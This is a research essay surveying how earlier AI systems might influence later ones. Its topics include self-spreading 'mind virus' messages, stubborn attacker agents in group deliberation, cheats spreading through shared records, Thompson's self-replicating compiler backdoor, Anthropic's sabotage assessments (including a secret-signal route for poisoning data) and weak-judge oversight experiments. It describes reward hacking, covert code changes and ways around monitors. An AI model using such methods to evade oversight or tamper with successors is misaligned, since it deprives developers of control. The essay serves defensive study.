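Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the instruction file gave almost complete protection, even against new messages the researchers evolved to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Having a task also helped, mainly because infected agents focused on it and didn't pass the message on. The messages largely failed to spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention. Papadopoulos and colleagues reasonably call the threat real but currently limited.

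### Following the majority

A newcomer may also find that the other agents already agree with one another. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in *Science Advances* which found that agents adopt the most popular opinion without being told to. Two follow-up studies suggest that this conformity can lead agents to accept wrong answers and unsafe values.

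How much models conform depends on the question. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 32% of the time when everyone else in the group gave it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a rate of 10.4% for models that could solve at least 70% of the tasks on their own. But in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80 to 88% of the time, even when its only support was that a few people had mentioned it casually. A model can check a factual answer against its own knowledge but may have no independent way to check what a group expects.

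Each model in *LLMs Trust Their Own* conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. More tasks will be hard for a weak newcomer, so we might expect it to conform more. Across the 12 models, less capable ones tended to conform more, but the pattern could easily be due to chance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no link between capability and conformity.

Ignoring the majority would not be a good defence either. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a single switch to the majority's answer could turn a group's loss into a gain if that answer was better, or a gain into a loss if it was worse.

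### One agent that never changes its mind

A single agent can also move a group if it refuses to change its position. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) gives the example of a network of agents from several companies, in which one company sets up its agent to push the group toward the decision that company wants.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) models how opinions spread among agents with an equation from the social sciences. An agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its starting belief, its current opinion and the opinions it hears. If the other agents give no weight to their starting beliefs, one agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings them all to its view, even if they give that opinion little weight.

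The fixed agent's task is harder if the others keep some attachment to their starting beliefs. Let *N* be the number of agents, *w* the share of attention that the others give the fixed agent, and ψ the share of an ordinary agent's final opinion that comes from the group rather than from its own starting belief. When everyone hears everyone else, the fixed agent has more than half the weight in the group's final average opinion if

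*w* > ((*N* − 2) / *N*) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ).

In a group of six where ψ is 0.8, the fixed agent needs about 17% of the attention. If each agent split its attention equally among its five peers, the fixed agent would get 20%, which is enough. In a group of 100, it would need about 25% but would get only about 1% from an equal split. If ψ were 0.5, it would need 67% even in the group of six.

An agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. If all messages pass through the fixed agent, it can dominate a group of six whenever ψ is above 0.4. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six real agents in which one, the attacker, defended a wrong answer for ten rounds. On questions that the group otherwise got right, the attacker moved 65% of the other agents from the right answer to a wrong one when it was at the centre, 33% when all the agents could talk to each other, and 24% when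 it was at the edge.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. He measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view, then used the results to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. When up to 10% of the agents were fixed in their opinions, the average opinion shifted by at most 15 percentage points. The fixed agents mainly stopped the others from agreeing. The shape of the network made almost no difference.

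Group size probably explains part of the disagreement. By my calculation, fixed agents who make up 10% of a very large group would dominate in Abedini and colleagues' model only if the others took about 90% of their opinions from the group. Abedini and colleagues' attackers also argued and rebutted, while Dhayalkar's fixed agents only stated how confident they were.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that the averaging model also cannot produce an opinion more extreme than those the group started with. Dhayalkar found that 22 to 68% of updates, depending on which of eight language models was used, went outside the range of the two opinions involved. For four of the models, small drifts of this kind led simulated groups to believe false claims, so a group can go wrong without a dominant member.

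### Protections for shared records

The table compares protections from Vaid's experiments. The conditions varied between experiments, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Protection | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit line reversing the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Note saying the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| Note admitting that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
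| Honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| Honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two chat warnings, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked best, but only if they came early and reached agents through the chat. When a cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a chat warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning against mind viruses was more effective, perhaps because it was in the agent's instructions from the start. An agent also loses nothing by rejecting a mind virus, whereas it fails a test if it refuses to cheat.

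Even when reviewers keep bad work out of the final product, other agents may still see it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help, and marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats. However, most reviewers let more cheats through when told the code had passed the tests, and even the strictest rejected some honest solutions.

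An empty record is a stronger protection. In one of Vaid's experiments, none of 155 agents with an empty record cheated in teams of seven, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But a newcomer with an empty record also can't benefit from its teammates' honest work. A compromise is to start a fresh conversation for each task and pass on only brief notes.

None of these studies directly tested limits on who can write to shared files. The mind virus results suggest restricting the instruction file first, since messages saved elsewhere spread much less. A developer could let agents write ordinary notes but require a person's approval for any change to standing instructions. This would not stop an idea from spreading within a single conversation.

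Abedini and colleagues propose adjusting how much agents trust one another based on how well each answers questions with known solutions. This should work against an attacker that is often wrong. But a more capable earlier system would probably answer those questions well and gain influence, including over matters of value that the questions do not test.

### Whether a stronger source spreads its habits further

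None of these studies varied the capability gap while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Which side was more capable? | Which model was older? | Was the influence intended? | What did the receivers know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Usually neither | Usually neither | No, though most experiments planted the first cheat | The rule against cheating |
| Hu and colleagues | Usually the receiver | Usually the source's base model | No | That the examples had passed the tests |
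| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Neither | Neither | Yes | Nothing about the threat, unless warned |
| Abedini and colleagues | Neither | Neither | Yes | Not which agent was the attacker |
| Dhayalkar | Neither | Neither | No | The peer's stated opinion |

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing whether a more capable source has more influence. They compared a cheat from the small Gemma-3-12B with a version of the same cheat that had passed through six generations of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Receiving agents saw five examples and could revise their code after failing. Of the Llama-3.3-70B agents that failed at first, 0% went on to cheat with Gemma's examples and 17% with Gemini's. For Qwen3-235B, the shares were 16% and 83%. Gemini's examples contained more persuasive justifications, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source's capability. But writing better justifications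 may be one way a stronger system gains influence.

A weak receiver may also be unable to copy a cheat. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B almost never copied one, whichever model supplied the examples. Under the formula for *R*, weakness can raise or lower *R*, because it reduces both the chance of copying a cheat and the number of honest solutions that dilute it. GPT-5.5 is highly capable but also copied very little at first, so willingness matters as well as ability.

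These experiments show that habits can spread among equally capable models, and from weaker models to stronger ones, so keeping stronger systems out of a group would not be enough to protect a newcomer. We don't yet know how much more influence a stronger system would have. The amount may differ between a cheat that takes skill to copy and an idea that an agent only has to repeat.

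## Code, tests and training tools inherited from an earlier system

Agents in a group can at least read what their teammates have written, but a model in training has no access to the software that trains it, even though that software shapes it in several ways.

The *training code* determines which examples the model learns from and how strongly each one changes its weights. A mistake in one line could let a whole file of examples bypass the data filter. In reinforcement learning, a program called a *grader* scores the model's attempts, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If a grader gives full marks to any program that finishes without an error message, the model may learn to suppress error messages instead of fixing the errors.

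*Tests* help developers decide whether to release the model. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,000 safety questions, but the testing software discards 50 of those failures as technical faults. The developers will then see 10 failures in 950 questions, about 1% instead of 6%. All of these programs rely on *libraries*, shared packages of code for jobs such as arithmetic and generating random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a white-box backdoor that an attacker could plant by controlling only the random numbers.

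The later system cannot protect itself from flaws in inherited software by being vigilant, because it receives no advice that it could accept or reject. A deliberate flaw can also affect it in the same way as an honest mistake. Its developers therefore have to provide the defence, and they now rely on AI for much of this software.

### How much of the code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

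An overall percentage does not show how much of the training software AI wrote. One line in a grader can affect a new model more than a thousand lines of a web page. But AI use has grown quickly among the people who run training experiments. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times higher in the research department in June 2026 than in November 2025, the biggest rise of any department.

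### Thompson's altered compiler

A *compiler* is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into a *binary*, the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and developers normally use the old version of a compiler to build the new one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) that clean source code therefore does not prove that a program is clean. His argument has five steps:

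1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material its author includes.
2. A compiler can know things that its source code does not state. To teach the C compiler the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's code number, 11, into the source and builds the compiler. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler knows what it means. Each version passes the number on to the next, although the source no longer contains it.
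3. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a flaw while building it. The finished login program accepted the user's password and also one that Thompson knew.
4. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. Thompson's second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source too, and insert both alterations into the next compiler. It copied itself using the trick from step 1.
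5. After building and installing this compiler once, the attacker deletes both alterations from the source.

People can now read every line of both programs and find nothing wrong, yet the compiler will still add the flaw whenever they build the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Inspecting the binary may not help either. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Schneier writes that the target of Thompson's demonstration noticed nothing even after disassembling the binaries (translating machine code back into readable instructions). The altered compiler had also tampered with the disassembler. An AI developer could be in a similar position if one model wrote the training software, the tests and the tools for auditing the next model.

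Thompson's second step is the closest parallel to AI training, because subliminal learning also passes on something that isn't explicit in the data. But his alteration copies itself perfectly, while student models usually acquired only part of a trait. His compiler also matched fixed patterns, so it might have missed a thoroughly rewritten login program. A capable coding model, by contrast, could probably recognise a grader however it was written.

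### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Many people thought that nothing could counter Thompson's attack until David A. Wheeler developed a method called *diverse double-compiling*. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler with an independent origin. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's developers say that they built it by running its source code through the same compiler. The check then works as follows:

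1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler. The result is a working compiler, the first rebuild. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate differently, so comparing them at this point would prove nothing.
2. Use the first rebuild to compile the same source again. This produces a second rebuild.
3. Compare the second rebuild with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

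If the suspect compiler is clean, the same translation rules produced both binaries from the same source, so they should match exactly. If the suspect adds hidden code to itself, the second rebuild will lack that code and the binaries will differ.

The independent compiler can be much slower and simpler than the suspect compiler, as long as it can handle the suspect's source code. The first rebuild might take an hour to do what the suspect does in a minute, but its output would be the same. The independent compiler also doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. If it contained some other alteration that affected the rebuild, the binaries would differ and reveal a problem. The check gives false reassurance only if both compilers carry the same tampering.

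Wheeler formally proved that the method can determine whether a binary corresponds to its source, and demonstrated it on four compilers. One was GCC, a large, widely used C compiler, and another was a small compiler that had been maliciously altered.

In a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's dissertation, the security specialist Gadi Evron (2009) pointed out that the chain of trust extends beyond compilers in both directions until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" could reasonably include many other components. This would let people check more of the chain in the same way, though they would still have to take some of it on faith.

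A match in Wheeler's method also does not show that the source is harmless. This limit matters more for code written by AI. Thompson had to hide his alterations because any reader would have noticed them, but a model more capable than its reviewers might leave a flaw in plain sight that looks like an ordinary mistake. Every uncompromised compiler would then reproduce the flaw in the binary. Reviewers would have to find it in the source, which can be hard when the model that wrote the code is much more capable than they are.

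### Which parts of AI training can be checked this way

A bit-by-bit comparison requires *reproducible builds*, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical file. Developers can often achieve this for ordinary software by removing incidental differences, such as the build date. Compilers, libraries and training programs are ordinary software, so Wheeler's approach applies to them directly.

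A similar check works for graders and data filters that follow fixed rules. A developer could write a second version of the grader, simple and slow, from the same specification, run both on the same 10,000 answers, and investigate every disagreement. This is less useful when the grader is a language model, because two models will often grade the same answer differently even when neither has been compromised.

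The training run is harder to check. It usually begins with random weights and takes the examples in random order. Developers can record and reuse those random choices, but rounding can still make two runs differ. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the order can change the rounded result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

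Developers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training, and then repeat a run exactly with the same software. But if that software has been tampered with, the repeat run will reproduce the effects. Wheeler's method needs independent software, and two training programs would probably round differently even if neither had been tampered with. Those tiny differences can grow over many steps until the final weights are far from matching. Comparing how the finished models behave is a poor substitute for comparing their weights, because it could easily miss a backdoor.

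A partial solution is to run both programs on short stretches of training, starting from the same saved weights and using the same examples, and check that the results agree to within rounding error. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer checks 50 at random. The chance of checking at least one affected stretch is about 93% if tampering affected 50 of them, but only 5% if it affected one. Spot checks are much better at finding widespread tampering than a single well-placed change.

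All of these checks are weaker if the tools come from the same source, as when a developer asks one model to write the original grader, the second grader and the program that compares them. Even without bad intent, the model may misread the specification in the same way each time.

The independent tool does not need to be fast, which makes it easier to find one. A person could write a small grader by hand, or a developer could use an old version of the code. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so a copy archived before then would be largely independent of Claude. It would probably need changes to work with current models and chips, and people would have to make those changes themselves or check them carefully.

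The analogy is weakest for training data. A compiler's source code specifies what the compiler should do, but no one can read a model's values from its training examples in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make a similar point in *AI Integrity* about security tools, which can flag a change to code but have much more difficulty with poisoned data once a model has learned from it. Having an independent model rewrite the data might remove a trait, as it did in Engels and Nanda's study. But the rewritten answers would differ from the originals for many harmless reasons, so an exact comparison would be meaningless.

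Banerjee and Aarne also describe a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives corrupt a leading coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs to American software. The agent's developer finds out nine months after its release. Companies and the government then have to replace years of work because they cannot tell safe code from tampered code. The attackers in this story are human, but an AI developer would face the same problem after discovering that a model had tampered with its training tools. Records of where each piece of code came from would narrow the search, if the model could not edit them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and strict access controls.

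### How Anthropic assesses tampering with successors

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered models in use in summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4. It put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently reviewed the assessment.

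The pilot and its successors consider two *pathways*, or routes to harm, that involve future models. In one, a model plants security weaknesses in Anthropic's code for later misaligned models to use. In the other, it poisons future models' training data.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why it would be difficult for Claude Opus 4.6 to plant a weakness in code for a later model to exploit. The weakness must be hard for Anthropic's staff to notice but easy for the later model to find. It must also make a real difference, but a later model far more capable than the staff might be able to break in without it. Planting such a weakness would take careful strategy or many attempts, and Anthropic expects that catching even a fairly small share of attempts would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

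For each pathway, Anthropic rates how strongly various factors reduce the risk. The table compares its ratings for Opus 4.6 in February with those for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Pathway | Factor reducing the risk | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in code | The model probably lacks the motive | Moderate | Moderate |
| Weaknesses in code | Monitoring and code review | Moderate | Moderate |
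| Weaknesses in code | Other security measures | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned data | The model probably lacks the motive | Strong | Moderate |
| Poisoned data | Data review and monitoring | Moderate | Weak |
| Poisoned data | Better checks in future | Weak | Weak |

The ratings for code did not change, but those for the two main protections against poisoned data each fell by one level in two months. In April Anthropic gave particular attention to data for training future automated monitors, which is usually filtered less strictly. It also described how Mythos Preview could get poisoned data past code review without the code looking suspicious. The model could put a secret signal into the instructions for generating data, then recognise the signal when it answered them. Anthropic thought the model would probably have to reason about the plan in text that its monitors could read.

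The evidence on motive comes from audits, internal use and *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In honeypots involving important internal code, Anthropic did not see the competent, consistently subtle sabotage that the code pathway would require. If Mythos Preview did leave a weakness, Anthropic thought the most likely cause would be an attempt to get around a technical obstacle during another task. A later system could therefore inherit a flaw that no model had planted to influence it.

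At Anthropic, people review the large majority of nontrivial code that goes directly into developing models, but only some research code. A weaker model, Opus 4.6, also read proposed changes, looking for errors, security holes and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. Being weaker need not disqualify it by Wheeler's standard. But it came from the same company as the stronger model, so the two may overlook some of the same things, and judging unfamiliar code takes more skill than comparing two files.

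In February Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested its automatic monitors end to end and that they did not cover all internal use. In April it knew of ways to bypass them, but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these because the model did not know about them and could not practise using them.

Anthropic's overall conclusion has become less reassuring. In February it rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and in April "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to Axios, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

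According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post about the August assessment, the assessment's most important claim is that current models have little ability to undermine oversight secretly. Many of the assessment's other arguments depend on this claim. For example, finding no sabotage is good evidence that there is none only if the models could not have hidden it. The post calls Anthropic's argument that deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk "unsatisfying". Anthropic's argument relies largely on the difficulty of evading the company's monitoring and on a lack of motive.

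An assessment can also miss part of the training process. Anthropic's February report did not consider the platforms on which contractors chat with models to provide feedback, and chats there ran without bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and said that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. The missing filters concerned biological weapons rather than sabotage.

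These assessments only partly fit the case of a weaker later system. A successor is usually more capable than the model that might tamper with it, although small models and automated monitors can be exceptions. The code pathway also mainly concerns helping a later model that is already misaligned. No pathway specifically covers changing a successor through an altered grader, though a separate one covers targeted bugs in safety research.

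### How little direct experiment there is

Very little experimental evidence bears directly on this route. Thompson's demonstration involved a human attacker and an ordinary compiler, and Anthropic's ratings are judgements based mostly on audits and monitoring. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that leading models in simulated workplaces sometimes covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts in ways that could affect later results. This shows that models can do so under test conditions, but not what would happen to a successor trained with the altered software. The experiment on choosing code changes under bad advice tested a finished model, which could at least compare the options.

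Researchers could test this directly by having a strong model write two versions of a grader, one sound and one with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Reviewers would try to identify the flawed version, and the researchers would train a small model with each version to see whether the flaw changes the model's behaviour. This would measure how well reviewers catch tampering and how much harm follows when they miss it, and with small models it would take fairly little compute.

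Anthropic's February report says its conclusions would be in doubt if a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 could, even on explicit instructions, plant a working backdoor in the company's production code that stayed undetected. Anthropic could then no longer assume that its ordinary security measures make this difficult.

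## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger one

Developers who use a trusted monitor to check a stronger model's work may trust the monitor because it seems too weak to carry out a secret plan, or because they trained it independently of the stronger model.

A monitor can be weak without having a separate history from the model it judges, and the reverse is also possible. A small model trained on a stronger model's output may have picked up that model's traits or mistakes. A powerful model from another company has a separate history, but it may be capable enough to deceive its developers.

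A weaker monitor also catches fewer flaws. Suppose a strong monitor catches 90% of the serious flaws in another model's code if it is honest, and none if it secretly sides with that model. A weak, honest monitor catches 40%. On average, the weak monitor catches more only if there is at least a 56% chance that the strong one sides with the other model. Developers could run both, and the weak monitor would still catch 40% even if the strong one caught none.

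Research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor, tests how well weaker models judge stronger ones. Most of it measures whether the judge reaches the right answer after hearing from the stronger model, not whether the judge's values change. The judge is usually older as well as weaker, since researchers tend to pair new models with earlier or smaller ones, but age matters little here, as in other conversations between models.

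### The debate experiments of 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways for a judge to learn from better-informed models. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. In a debate, two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In a *consultancy*, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

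| Help the judge received | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed much of the gap but not all of it. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

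The debaters' advantage was access to the story, and the judges were otherwise about as capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested differences in ability. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before weaker judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared on tasks where the judge could see all the information the debaters had. On those tasks, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.

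The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions where both models had the same information, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge that agreed every time would have scored 84%, so high accuracy with a good adviser is little evidence that the judge is using its own judgement. Judges in debates were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly.

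In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants, who each argue for one answer without an opponent, did not improve judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from reading both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

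### When a critic helps a weak judge

Newer experiments help explain these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nobody told either copy to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

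The table compares judging with and without the critic. The gain is in points on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of debates it judged correctly.

| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% |
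| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (may be chance) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | None | 53% |

The two pairs with the widest capability gaps had some of the largest gains, so the judge could still benefit when the gap was wide. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it recognised correct solutions better than the judge did and the judge tested its claims. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

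In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this task, and its presence made the judge less independent. When gpt-oss-20B heard only from the model defending its solution, it did its own checking in 82% of the sampled cases. With a critic present, it did so in 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

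One critique was enough. Removing all the later speeches made no measurable difference to the judges' verdicts.

### People gained more than AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single consultant left it roughly unchanged.

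Results for AI judges varied. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were released shortly after Opus 4.5, and the researchers considered them weaker based on benchmark rankings. They therefore fit the question in both age and strength, although the capability gap was small. After hearing Opus 4.5 argue both sides, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash from 93% to 96%, though the second rise could be chance.

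GPT-5.2 did much worse when its instructions gave it a false general belief about the topic. Its accuracy in that condition fell from 17% before the debate to 6% after it, even though one debater had argued for the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given similar false beliefs, improved from 4% to 20%. Debate may therefore not reliably correct a false belief that a later system has inherited through its training data, though an instruction to hold a belief is only a rough substitute for a belief acquired in training.

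### Training a strong model against a weak judge

A judge's task is harder when its verdicts train the model it is judging, because that model can learn which mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers intended this setup to represent how companies might use one generation of AI to train the next.

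Without a critic, the judge's approval of the solutions kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. The model had learned to win approval for wrong answers. In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. With this critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training against the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. The larger practical benefit of debate is that accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

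Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, but letting the model answer its critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. A developer can therefore partly make up for a weak judge by adding another round of argument.

In early runs of the debate experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers capped the objections' length. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But the cap also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The debates were about mathematics, which has definite answers, so the result may not carry over to questions of value, where a judge has less to check.

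### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to supervise, and an opponent, which tries to defeat the supervision. They had many models play both roles and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

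*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

A model's rating in a game can differ from its general rating, because the game might favour the guard or extra ability might help one role more than the other. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a line for each role, showing how a model's rating in the game changes with its general rating. They took the general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

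They also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

For example, suppose the final opponent is 400 general points above the first guard. Skill in both roles rises one point for each general point, and the game gives guards a 400-point head start over equally capable opponents. The options are:

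1. If the first guard supervises the opponent directly, the head start cancels the gap. *H* equals *G*, and the chance of success is 50%.
2. With one model halfway between them, each guard faces an opponent only 200 general points above it. The guard's rating in the game is then 200 points higher than its opponent's, which gives a 76% chance at each stage and 58% overall.
3. With two models between them, each stage has an 82% chance of success, but there are three stages, so the overall chance is 56%.

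Without the head start, direct supervision succeeds 9% of the time and two-stage supervision 6%. So supervising in stages helps only when the supervisor already has an advantage in the task.

The table shows the estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages.

| Game | What the guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
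| Mafia | Find, with other players, the one hidden enemy among six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%, so very little of the estimated success in Debate can come from real supervision.

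These percentages come from the fitted lines and assume that skill never levels off. In actual games of Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger opponents won more often mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to notice. The 10% estimate may therefore be too pessimistic for that task, though the programs were much simpler than real software. Researchers also told the opponents to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves for its own reasons might act differently.

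### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models share mistakes. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, they have 9 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible above chance, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

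Nine models then marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models tend to agree with good judges. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

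No model in this experiment was trying to influence the judge. A later system might therefore approve an earlier one's mistakes even if the earlier system is honest.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and also found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or base architecture.

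A weaker judge may have an advantage because, although it makes more mistakes, they are mostly different from the stronger model's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of leading models with those of small open ones when judging which of two answers was better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. This advantage could shrink if the small model had learned from the large one's output.

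### Judging work without the author's arguments

One way to protect a weak judge is to show it the work but not the author's argument for it. Similarly, the model in the vigilance harness rated an action without seeing the adviser's message.

Several results support this design. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a consultant. Elasky and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept a model's solution when the model defended it, whether the solution was right or wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the source article itself.

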